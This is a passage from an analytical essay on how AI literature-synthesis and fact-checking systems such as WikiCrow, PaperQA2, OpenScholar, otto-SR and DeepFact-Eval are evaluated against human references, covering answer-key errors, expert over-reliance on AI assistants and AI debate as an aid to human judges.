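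The pilot's annotators concentrated well on the first several claims, then grew less accurate as the session went on. Shorter batches might therefore help experts catch some of the errors they miss when tired, without adding another expert, although the experiment did not test this.

When only one expert is available, a disagreement between that expert and an automatic checker is also hard to interpret. In their pilot study, Abu Ahmad and colleagues found only modest agreement between current fact-checking tools and expert judgements on scientific content. This would show that the tools are poor if the experts were nearly always right, but if experts miss errors as often as those in DeepFact did, the tools could have been right in some of the disagreements.

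## Can a model's synthesis be more accurate than the human reference?

Experts who miss errors when they check a text will also make some when they write one. Yet researchers have long scored model output by how closely it matches a human-written reference. Under that rule, a model can equal the reference but never beat it. Since 2024, several groups have had experts judge model and human work separately, and the experts have sometimes rated the model's work higher. Whether that work is also more accurate depends on what the experts judged.

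### Scoring by closeness to a human text

A common measure called ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. In its simplest form:

score = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose eelgrass disappeared from the inner part of Harle Bay in 1938, but the author of the reference misread the record and wrote, "Eelgrass disappeared from the inner bay in 1934." Four answers would score as follows:

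| Model's answer | True? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eelgrass disappeared from the inner bay in 1934. | No | 1.00 |
| Eelgrass disappeared from the inner bay in 1938. | Yes | 0.88 |
| Eelgrass disappeared from the inner bay in 1938 and from the outer bay in 1952. | Yes | 0.61 |
| The inner bay had lost its eelgrass by 1938. | Yes | 0.35 |

The only false answer gets a perfect score. The third answer loses marks for including a true fact that the reference left out, and the fourth loses them mostly for its wording. A language model used as the grader to compare meanings would not penalize the wording, but it would still mark all three true answers wrong because of the date. If 10% of the facts in a reference are wrong, a model that gets everything right can score only 90%, below the 100% it would get by copying the mistakes.

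*OpenScholar* (Asai, He et al., 2024) used ROUGE-L to score answers to questions about individual AI papers. GPT-4o scored 21.2 out of 100 when it answered from memory and 18.3 when it also received passages from the literature. With the passages, its score for citing sources that support its statements rose from 0 to 53.6. A measure that falls when a model starts citing real evidence is not much use for research questions, although the higher citation score doesn't prove that the answers became more accurate.

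For broader computer science questions, the same researchers replaced the reference with a list of points that a good answer should contain, 4.4 per question on average. A list doesn't penalise a model for its wording, but a correct point that the annotators didn't think of still earns no credit. The annotators also often asked for background that the question didn't strictly require, which favours models because they write background well. When two annotators wrote separate lists for ten questions, the scores from the two lists had an average correlation of only about 0.6.

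Researchers check automatic measures like these by comparing them with people's ratings. *New Paradigm for Evaluating Scholar Summaries* does this with summaries of 100 scientific papers. The comparison can't show whether the raters are right.

### WikiCrow against Wikipedia

Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), most of them at FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for biology, wrote *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*. They checked model and human articles against the sources each article cited, so neither article was treated as the correct answer.

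Their system, PaperQA2, turns a question into a keyword search and splits the papers it finds into passages. A language model summarises the most promising passages and scores their relevance. The system can then search again or follow citations to other papers before it writes an answer from the best summaries. WikiCrow runs PaperQA2 several times to write an encyclopedia article about a human gene, with sections on topics such as the gene's structure and role in disease.

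The researchers had WikiCrow write new articles about 240 genes that already had reasonably complete Wikipedia articles. They sampled statements from the Wikipedia articles and paired each with a WikiCrow statement about the same gene. They removed the formatting and renumbered the references so that graders could not easily tell which source a statement came from. Four outside researchers recorded whether each statement had a citation and whether it was correct according to the literature it cited.

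| Grade | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

Counting only the statements with citations, the sources supported 86.1% of WikiCrow's and 71.2% of Wikipedia's.

The paper reports a sample of 375 statements, but 375 is the number of gradings. Forty statements had more than one grader, so there were at most 335 different statements. The percentages are consistent with 23 unsupported gradings out of 171 for WikiCrow and 42 out of 169 for Wikipedia, and the graders presumably marked the other 35 "not applicable". With samples of this size, the true gap between the two rates of unsupported statements could be from about 3 to 20 percentage points. The graders agreed on 31 of the 40 statements they shared.

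The researchers then sorted the unsupported statements by type of error. They found 12 reasoning errors in WikiCrow's statements and 26 in Wikipedia's. In these, the statement contradicted its sources, went further than they did, or had no support in any of them. They also found 10 attribution errors in WikiCrow's statements and 16 in Wikipedia's. In these, another source in the article probably supported the statement, or the citation was too broad. The difference in attribution errors could easily be due to chance, so the researchers credit WikiCrow's advantage largely to better reasoning.

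### Does that make WikiCrow more accurate?

Graders were instructed to judge only whether a statement was "correct as cited", not whether it was true in general. A WikiCrow statement that faithfully repeats a mistaken paper would therefore pass, while a true Wikipedia statement would fail if it had the wrong citation or cited a database the reader has to search. Even some of the 26 reasoning errors could be true statements that the editor sourced badly. The study shows that WikiCrow's statements matched their citations more often than Wikipedia's did. They were probably more accurate too, but the study didn't measure that.

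How the researchers split the articles into statements may also have helped WikiCrow. They took Wikipedia's statements from paragraphs, but ended WikiCrow's at a list of references or a paragraph break. A statement failed if even one sentence in it was unsupported, so Wikipedia's statements had more chances to fail if they tended to be longer.

Wikipedia is also a fairly weak baseline in this subject. Volunteers write it, and only 3,639 of the 19,255 human protein-coding genes had an article longer than a stub. A review article by specialists would have been a harder test. WikiCrow's rate of 13.5% can't be compared directly with the 8% rate of major quotation errors that Baethge and Jergas found in medical papers, because the grading rules differ too much, but it gives no reason to think WikiCrow would be more accurate than specialists.

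Bayer reviewed the study in *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)" than human Wikipedia editors*, published in The Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors run. He observes that the grading rules seem looser than Wikipedia's own, because a statement could pass without support if any biology undergraduate would know it. This rule applied to both sets of articles, so it would favour WikiCrow only if WikiCrow's articles contained more such background. Bayer also notes that the paper had not been peer reviewed, and that WikiCrow's website listed 235 articles instead of 240, some of them apparently without a Wikipedia counterpart. But he credits the researchers with describing their methods in detail and publishing the individual ratings.

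FutureHouse was testing its own system, so it had an interest in the result. The graders were outsiders who didn't know where the statements came from, which removes much of that concern, though the researchers sorted the errors into types themselves. FutureHouse's head, Sam Rodriques, also reports an unfavourable result in the announcement *PaperQA2*, where he writes that articles by an older version of the system were less accurate on average than Wikipedia's.

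### Fewer wrong answers to literature questions

Skarlinski and colleagues also tested PaperQA2 on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about details in recent biology papers. Each answer should appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. Nine people who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science answered the questions in rounds of 20. They had up to a week for each round and could use any search tool, but the researchers asked them to avoid AI.

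Both PaperQA2 and the human experts could decline to answer. Of the questions they did answer, PaperQA2 got 85.2% right and the people 73.8%. Of all the questions, PaperQA2 got 66.0% right and the people 67.7%, which is not a significant difference. For every 100 questions, the results were roughly:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Human experts | 68 | 24 | 8 |

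PaperQA2 answered no more questions correctly than the people did, but it gave half as many wrong answers because it declined more often, which is valuable in a research assistant. However, the payment scheme encouraged people to guess, since they earned a bonus for each correct answer and were paid the same for a wrong answer as for a blank. If wrong answers had cost them money, they might have skipped their weakest guesses and come closer to PaperQA2's precision.

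The researchers designed PaperQA2 using the first 147 questions and wrote the other 101 after most of that work. The system's accuracy was about the same on both sets, which they take as evidence that they had not tuned it too closely to the earlier questions. But precision was about ten points lower on the new questions with each of the three language models they tried. With GPT-4-Turbo, for example, it fell from 91.3% to 81.8%. The new questions may have been harder, but this can't be checked without a separate human score for them. PaperQA2's advantage in precision on unseen questions might therefore be smaller than the headline figures.

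Rodriques announced that PaperQA2 "achieves higher accuracy" than PhD-level and postdoctoral biologists. By the paper's definitions, it has higher precision but slightly lower accuracy than they do.

### Experts who saw the model's argument

A third system from the same group, ContraCrow, looks for claims that other papers contradict. For example, a 2010 study found that colorectal cancer patients with more of a protein called LEF1 in their tumours lived longer, while a 2011 study found the opposite. ContraCrow checked 3,180 claims from 93 randomly chosen biology papers and flagged 6.85% of the claims, or 2.34 per paper.

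Five experts reviewed 100 of the flagged claims and agreed with ContraCrow on about 70% of them. They could see ContraCrow's reasoning and the passages it had cited. The researchers worried that this information might sway the experts, so they ran a second test on 30 claims, 20 of which ContraCrow had flagged as contradicted. This time the experts saw the passages ContraCrow had considered but not its reasoning. They agreed with each other on 75.5% of claims and with ContraCrow on only 60.4%. Calling every claim contradicted would have matched ContraCrow on 20 of the 30, or 67%.

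The drop may be partly due to the harder task, since the experts had to read up to 15 passages without any guide to what mattered. But the drop also means that the 70% figure can't be treated as an independent judgement.

ContraCrow's results on known-answer items are also hard to reconcile with experts agreeing with 70% of its flags. On test statements made from LitQA2 questions, it wrongly flagged 7% of those that the literature supports. At that rate on claims from real papers, it would raise about as many false alarms as the total number of flags it actually raised, so hardly any of its flags would be right. ContraCrow may well raise fewer false alarms on real claims than on the test statements. It correctly reported a lack of evidence for 98% of 42 claims that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had ever studied. But the researchers describe 1.64 contradictions per paper (70% of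 2.34) as a lower bound, which is only a safe conclusion if the experts would have reached the same verdicts without seeing ContraCrow's reasoning.

### What experts prefer to read

Asai and colleagues built OpenScholar at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It answers research questions from 45 million open-access papers, reviews its own draft, searches again if something is missing, and checks its citations. Nature published the work on 4 February 2026, and Ai2 announced it the same day in *Now in Nature* (2026). The details below come from the 2024 preprint, and its models are now old.

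Twelve PhD students and postdocs wrote 108 questions in their own fields and answered them, spending nearly an hour on each. Sixteen experts then compared these answers with the models' answers. A separate automatic check scored the models' citations from 0 to 100, based on whether statements had supporting citations and whether each citation was needed.

| System | Model preferred | Tie | Human preferred | Citation score |
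|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 0.7 |
| OpenScholar with a small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 42.8 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 37.5 |

GPT-4o working from memory clearly lost to the human authors. With OpenScholar's search and revision steps, the same model won easily.

The two OpenScholar versions change places depending on the measure. Experts liked the GPT-4o version much better, but the small model's citations scored higher. Anyone who treated the 70% as a measure of accuracy would pick the system with the weaker citations. (Both citation scores are probably too low, because the check looked at one sentence at a time and ignored citations in neighbouring sentences.)

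The experts rated answers for organisation, coverage, relevance and usefulness. None of these criteria measures whether the statements are true, and at five minutes per comparison the experts had little time to check. Of the 59 explanations the researchers read, 29% gave coverage as a main reason for the expert's choice and 9% gave citations. Some experts complained that the models cited outdated papers or missed the most representative ones.

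Longer answers tend to cover more. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) gives averages from the published paper of 1,447 and 706 words for the two model versions, against 424 for the human answers. To test whether length explained the result, the researchers had GPT-4o shorten 50 of its answers to about 333 words. Experts preferred the shortened answers or called a tie 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full answers. Length therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, although a good summary of a long answer can still cover more than a person can in an hour.

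The researchers also claim that OpenScholar cites sources about as accurately as human experts do. The University of Washington's *OpenScholar matches human experts in synthesizing and citing scientific research* sensibly reports this separately from the 51% preference. The Times Higher Education headline presents the preference as better performance. The researchers don't claim this, and according to a Nature Asia press release (2026), they think systems like this cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

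### Correcting the reference first

Researchers can also correct a human answer key before scoring answers against it. Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and his colleagues did this for part of their test of otto-SR, which uses language models to do systematic reviews. A systematic review looks for every study on a medical question, extracts the results and often combines them into one estimate.

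The first part of the test in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* was choosing which studies to include. Otto-SR and graduate-level researchers screened 32,357 search results from five published reviews, and the original reviewers' final decisions counted as correct. By that standard, otto-SR found 96.7% of the eligible studies and the human screeners found 81.7%, and each wrongly accepted about 2% of the rest. This is good evidence that otto-SR beat the human screeners, because both were scored against the same decisions. It can't show that otto-SR beat the original reviewers, because including an eligible study they had overlooked would have counted as an error.

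For the second part, otto-SR and the human researchers copied a total of 4,495 data points from studies. Blinded adjudicators checked the original reviews' entries, and the corrected entries served as the answer key. Suppose a review recorded 12 deaths in a trial and otto-SR recorded 21. An adjudicator who doesn't know where either number came from opens the trial report, finds 21 in the table, and corrects the key. Scored against the original entry, otto-SR would have been marked wrong. Against the corrected key, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and the human researchers 79.7%.

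How far to trust this result depends on which entries the adjudicators examined. The abstract says only that two people reviewed every discrepancy. If the adjudicators skipped entries on which otto-SR and the original review agreed, any mistake those two shared stayed in the answer key. A human researcher who copied the right number would then be marked wrong. Checking a random sample of the entries on which otto-SR and the review agreed would show how often this happens.

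Adjudicators also need a rule for what counts as an error. If a trial reports deaths after both 30 and 90 days, the right entry depends on which figure the review wanted. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) used blinded adjudicators to compare human extraction with extraction by a language model and a human reviewer. They list as a limitation that classifying errors "required subjective judgment". Blinding stops adjudicators from deliberately favouring one side, but it doesn't resolve ambiguous entries.

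Finally, Cao and colleagues had otto-SR repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for careful systematic reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original authors' 64. After two people had verified its output, the main result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. This is the most practical of the findings, because people checked the additional studies. But because otto-SR was also updating the reviews, some of the additional studies may have come out after the original searches, and the Cochrane authors can't fairly be said to have missed those. The abstract doesn't say how many there were.

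The researchers' claims about otto-SR vary in strength. The June 2025 abstract that Price (2025) reposted says that it "outperformed traditional dual human workflows", and the project page (2025) calls its performance "superhuman". What appears to be a later version of the abstract says only that it "showed high performance". The weaker claim seems about right because outsiders can't test the system, which the developers had not released to the public as of 2026, according to the UBC Wiki.

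otto-SR's score also does not carry over to other models. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini on extracting data from medical trials, and still describes automating this work as "a significant challenge".

### What can judges decide if they know no more than the authors?

OpenScholar's judges had the same qualifications as the people who wrote the human answers, and 12 of the 16 had written some of those answers, though nobody judged answers to their own questions. Judges can still find mistakes made by equally skilled writers, because noticing that a cited paper doesn't contain a number takes less skill than writing a good review. WikiCrow's graders and otto-SR's adjudicators could find such mistakes because they had the sources to check against.

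Judges who rely mainly on what they already know are less able to tell whether the model's synthesis is more accurate than the reference, because they are likely to have read the same papers as the reference's authors and to share some of their mistakes. If most seagrass specialists attribute the losses in Harle Bay to warming and the model's synthesis attributes them to dredging, a judge may mark it down for disagreeing with the field, much as ROUGE-L would give it a lower score for differing from the reference.

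Judges also miss errors, as the DeepFact experts did. If they never flag a correct statement, then

measured error rate = true error rate × share of errors the judges notice

Judges who miss errors can still rank two texts correctly if they miss the same share in each. But suppose the model and the human author are each wrong in 20% of their statements, and the judges notice 60% of the human's errors but only 40% of the model's because the model writes more smoothly. The human's measured error rate would be 12% and the model's 8%, so the model would appear more accurate. Hiding who wrote each text wouldn't help, because the smoother writing would still influence the judges.

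If WikiCrow's lead over Wikipedia came only from graders missing more of WikiCrow's errors, they would have had to catch Wikipedia's errors at nearly twice the rate (24.9 ÷ 13.5 = 1.8). That seems unlikely because they had the cited papers, so at least part of the lead is probably real. A future study could test this by planting the same errors in both texts and comparing how many the graders catch.

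The comparisons also provide little evidence about the claims that are hardest to judge. A gene article or a table of trial data consists mostly of facts that a grader can check against a single paper. In the Kosmos test, scientists accepted a much smaller share of the statements that interpreted the data and the literature together. The dredging claim is one of these interpretive statements, and a grader who only checked its citations would learn little about whether it is true.

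Even a model that is more accurate than the reference can't simply replace it. Suppose WikiCrow's cited statements are true 86% of the time and Wikipedia's 71% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree and exactly one is right, WikiCrow will be right about 71% of the time. An editor who always sided with WikiCrow would choose the wrong version in more than a quarter of these disputes, so someone would still have to check the sources.

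## Can an AI assistant make annotators more reliable?

Experts and models make different mistakes, so an annotator who consults a model might catch errors that either would miss alone. But the annotator might also copy the model's mistakes. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have measured both effects, and which one is larger depends heavily on what the assistant shows the annotator and when.

### Settling disputes before scoring

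An ordinary benchmark fixes its answer key and then scores verifiers against it. Huang and colleagues let verifiers challenge the key first, in a procedure they call audit-then-score. Each entry in their key contains a claim, the report it came from, a label and a written reason for the label. When a new verifier arrives, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The verifier labels every claim and gives its reasons.
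2. Wherever its label differs from the key, it submits its evidence as a challenge.
3. An expert compares the two sets of reasons and accepts the new label only if its evidence or reasoning is stronger.
4. The accepted labels and reasons replace the old ones in the key.
5. The researchers score the verifier against the revised key.

A marine biologist might label the claim about sugar and heatwaves "Supported" because of a tank experiment, while a verifier labels it "Inconclusive" and cites a later field study in which shaded eelgrass survived a heatwave as well as other eelgrass. The biologist then reads the field study. If it is sound, the answer key changes to "Inconclusive" and the verifier's answer counts as correct, whereas an ordinary benchmark would have marked it wrong. The original label stays if the study turns out to describe a different species.

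Huang and colleagues ran three rounds of review with the experts who had written the original labels. The first round used SmolAgents, a general research agent, running on GPT-4.1. The second used the team's own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, on the same model, and the third used DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5. The team told the experts that the verifier's labels and the experts' own both contained errors, but not how good each verifier was.

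| Round | Verifier under review | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Known-answer items right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The three reviews together took about half as long as the original labelling. Experts could have skipped some disputes with little loss of accuracy. When the researchers replayed the rounds with a random three-quarters of the disputes, accuracy still reached 89.5%, though it reached only 76.2% with a quarter of them.

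### Who changed their minds?

Huang and colleagues also published a table of human and AI decisions on the 143 known-answer items. Its totals match the first round, and the percentages convert to these counts:

| Expert at first | Assistant | Expert after review | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3% |
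| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 2.8% |

The experts alone were right on 61% of items, the assistant on 73%, and the experts after review on 80%. On 40 items the expert had been wrong and the assistant right, and the expert adopted the correct answer on 32 of them (80%). On 23 items the expert had been right and the assistant wrong, and the assistant misled the expert on four of them (17%). With so few items, the true rate of being misled could be from about 7% to 37%.

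In total, the experts settled 51 of these 63 disputes correctly (81%). Someone who always sided with the assistant would have settled only 40 correctly (63%). So the experts did more than defer to the assistant, which seems to me the best evidence for the procedure.

Review didn't help with the 16 items that both the expert and the assistant got wrong. When the only labels are "supported" and "unsupported", an expert and an assistant who are both wrong must agree, so there is no dispute to settle. Always choosing the correct label when the two disagreed would have given 127 correct labels, or 89%. The experts slightly exceeded 89% by the third round because stronger verifiers disputed some of the remaining errors. But if neither the biologist nor any verifier thinks of eelgrass disease, the wrong label on the dredging claim will remain after every round.

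### How much of the gain came from the experts?

It is unclear how much of the rise from 60.8% to 90.9% came from the experts and how much from the AI's evidence. The experts saw the same claims in each round, so they had more time with them and knew the reports better. People also catch some of their own mistakes on a second look, and no comparison group rechecked its labels without AI.

The decision table can't fill this gap. No expert changed a label that the assistant agreed with, but experts may never have taken a second look at those labels. The number of claims fell from round to round, which suggests that experts reopened mainly the disputed ones. The unchanged labels are therefore weak evidence that a second look achieves little on its own. Experts could also use the disputes themselves as a hint about which labels to doubt, so a useful control group would receive the same list of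 disputed claims without the assistant's evidence.

About a month after the last round, the experts relabelled the ordinary claims, and 92.7% of their labels matched their earlier decisions. They could see all the assistants' verdicts and reasons while relabelling, so the result shows that their decisions were stable, but not that they could now judge the claims unaided.

The gain also looks smaller when compared with the last assistant's own accuracy. DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5 scored 87.2% on the whole test set, although this was against an answer key it had just helped to revise. If it was equally accurate on the 143 known-answer items, it got about 125 right, while the experts got 130. The experts' review would then have added about four percentage points to the assistant's accuracy, compared with about eight in the first round. Huang and colleagues also had AI systems review one another's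 labels, and the two DeepFact-Eval versions did better together than either did alone, so some of the experts' remaining contribution may not have required an expert.

### A verifier that helped revise its own key

DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report to work out what a claim means, writes several search queries and summarises the documents it finds. It then asks each document follow-up questions about details that the summary left out, and searches again if the evidence is too thin. Huang and colleagues compared it with other verifiers on the final key, all running on GPT-4.1:

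| Verifier | What it reads | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Search excerpts | 52.5% | Negligible |
| Factcheck-GPT | Search excerpts | 55.0% | Negligible |
| SAFE | Search excerpts | 55.9% | Negligible |
| FIRE | Search excerpts | 58.5% | Negligible |
| SmolAgents | Web pages | 68.8% | $0.62 |
| GPT-Researcher | Passages from web pages | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | Whole documents | 76.3% | $0.21 |
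| DeepFact-Eval | Whole documents | 83.4% | $1.16 |

About 59% of the test claims are supported, so labelling every claim "Supported" would have beaten all of the first four. SAFE correctly labelled only 41% of the supported claims. One reason may be that these verifiers label small claims, so a single mistake was enough to fail a whole sentence. By contrast, GPT-Researcher labelled 99% of the supported claims correctly, but it also labelled most of the unsupported ones as supported.

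When DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the answer key in the second and third rounds, an expert reviewed its argument and could change the key in its favour. Most of its rivals did not have this advantage. Disagreements by FIRE and SAFE counted as errors, because Huang and colleagues did not open another round for verifiers that failed to beat DeepFact-Eval on the known-answer items, and no rival did. That is a sensible way to save money, but a weaker verifier can still be right about a particular claim.

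I doubt this explains the whole lead. SmolAgents also had a round of review and still scored only 68.8%. DeepFact-Eval also led on the known-answer items, whose labels were fixed in advance. It matched about 85% of the original labels in SciFact, which it had no part in revising, though the researchers didn't run the other verifiers on that dataset. But the 83.4% and the lead are probably both somewhat inflated. Huang and colleagues plan to have experts recheck the key whenever AI-led revisions have changed more than 5% of its labels, which should limit any drift towards one verifier's tendencies. Giving every verifier the same chance to dispute the key would make the ranking fairer.

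### What should the assistant show?

An annotator over-relies on an assistant when its mistakes make the annotator less accurate than they would have been without it. Developers also train models on human ratings, and rewarding answers that people wrongly approve of can make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested which kinds of help cause over-reliance. Crowdworkers judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, such as the claim that certain elements act as fertilizers for algae. The assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers divided the crowdworkers into ten groups of about 72 people. Nine groups saw different parts of the assistant's output, and the tenth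 got no help.

The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. It was right about only 60.5% of them, judged against the majority vote of three raters specially trained in fact-checking.

| What annotators saw | Accuracy | When the assistant was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
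| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full outputs arguing opposite sides | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Annotators who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts did best when the assistant was right but much worse than unaided annotators when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Only the quotations both helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the annotator still had to decide what the quotations showed.

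Annotators over-relied on the assistant's verdicts even though every version of it carried warnings that it could be misleading. In a further test, annotators who could double their pay by being accurate still did so.

DeepFact's experts saw verdicts with reasons, the combination that did the most harm here, yet the assistant rarely misled them. Their expertise may have protected them, but so may committing to a label before they saw the assistant's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide first reduced over-reliance. Other annotation projects could easily do the same.

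Two other studies suggest the same. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. Participants received the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or a language model's explanation. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the full article, while people with explanations accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. The prompt put explanations at a disadvantage by telling the model to justify the answer even when it was wrong, but an assistant that fails to detect its own mistake would do much the same.

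In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels that an AI system had already filled in. The paper reports that annotators who liked AI less were more accurate because they corrected more of its errors. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had already found that people relied too much on AI when fact-checking, and proposed countering this by showing them explanations for and against each claim.

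### Sending only the doubtful claims to people

Jain and colleagues' assistant labeled 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided crowdworkers. But the crowdworkers did better on the 280 doubtful sentences, with 71.3% correct against the assistant's 60.5%. The researchers therefore used the assistant's label when it was confident and the crowd's label when it wasn't.

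To measure the assistant's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and calculated the share of the rest that gave the most common verdict. If that share was 62% or less, they sent the sentence to crowdworkers. This raised accuracy by 10.8 points on the 15% of sentences that were sent, which increased accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. When the crowdworkers also had search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%.

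These gains are probably slightly overstated. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same sentences they used to report the result. The assisted crowd also included people who had practised in earlier rounds. In a later experiment, practised crowdworkers without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, so the quotations may account for only part of the rise to 91.3%. By then, quotations no longer gave a significant benefit, and showing people the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

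Routing depends on the assistant being unsure when it is likely to be wrong. It did fairly well at this on everyday facts, but a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all 50 runs, and no person would then see the claim. The test also used only claims that trained raters could settle. If the model were unsure whether dredging killed the eelgrass and the claim went to a crowdworker, the crowdworker would probably be no better able to judge it.

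### Debate for judges who lack the knowledge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Ideally, each debater exposes the other's errors, so the judge doesn't need to know what to look for. An annotator who has never heard of eelgrass disease might learn of it from the debater arguing against dredging.

Two experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) studied 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, who judged claims such as "homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks". *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) used unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as supersonic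 aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant read only one debate, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

| Experiment | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
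| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser didn't. In the COVID-19 study, the single adviser was especially effective at talking judges out of correct answers. Judges who began with the right answer switched about half the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

The 16-point rise that Carro and colleagues report is weaker evidence than it seems. Their percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group, so its final accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the adviser group, and the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The COVID-19 study gives stronger evidence, with 448 sessions for each kind of help. But its debaters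 had reference sources to quote from, and a judge of an obscure claim may not have any.

Combining several judges' votes helped more than having them talk. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and took a majority vote after the debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Groups that discussed the debate for up to ten minutes were no more accurate afterwards than before (62.2% and 63.0%). Weaker AI judges gained less reliably than people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop might be due to chance.

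Jain and colleagues' version of debate did not help annotators at all. Their assistant was not trained to argue for both sides, and annotators had to read twice as much text as in any other condition, so many may have ignored it. AI critiques have had mixed results. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, a 2024 model that finds bugs in code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

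Most debate experiments also omit real annotators' knowledge that the model is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants this and gave them specialist questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Some participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before questioning it, while others questioned it straight away. Reading the arguments improved accuracy on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall accuracy. In a second study, people searched online to check the model's long answers and became more confident in them, including the incorrect ones.

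Recchia and colleagues argue that any method of helping a judge should beat accepting the model's answer. In the two experiments with a single adviser, the researchers had it argue for the wrong answer in about half the sessions, so accepting its answer would have been right only about half the time. A judge who is right 70% of the time after a debate clearly beats that, but would do worse than someone who accepted every verdict from a verifier that is right 87% of the time.

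## What happens to a benchmark when its answer key is wrong?

A verifier with a reported accuracy of 87% agrees with the answer key on 87% of claims. People wrote most of that key, and some of their labels are wrong. These errors matter little while models perform poorly. Once a model makes fewer errors than the key contains, the key's errors can hide the model's progress or cause it to rank below a worse one.

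### Random errors

Suppose every claim in a benchmark is either supported or unsupported, and a share e of the labels is wrong. A model with true accuracy p scores a point when it and the key are both right. It also scores when both are wrong, because with only two labels they must then agree. If the model's mistakes are independent of the key's:

score = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With 15% of the labels wrong, the results are:

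| Model's true accuracy | Score | Apparent mistakes that are really the key's |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 21% |
| 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 77% |
| 100% | 85% | 100% |

The models stay in the right order, but the gap between the second and third shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, so a small test is less likely to detect the gap. As a model improves, a larger share of its apparent mistakes come from errors in the key. These errors also make a model look overconfident. A model that is 95% sure of each answer and right 95% of the time will score only 81.5% on the benchmark.

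Anyone who knows e can recover the true accuracy:

p = (score − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)

But the estimate of true accuracy is very sensitive to e, the answer key's error rate. A score of 81.5% implies a true accuracy of 91% if e is 12%, 95% if it is 15%, and 99% if it is 18%.

On open-ended questions, a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong key, so the score is close to p(1 − e). The 95% model would score about 81%, and a perfect model would still score 85%.

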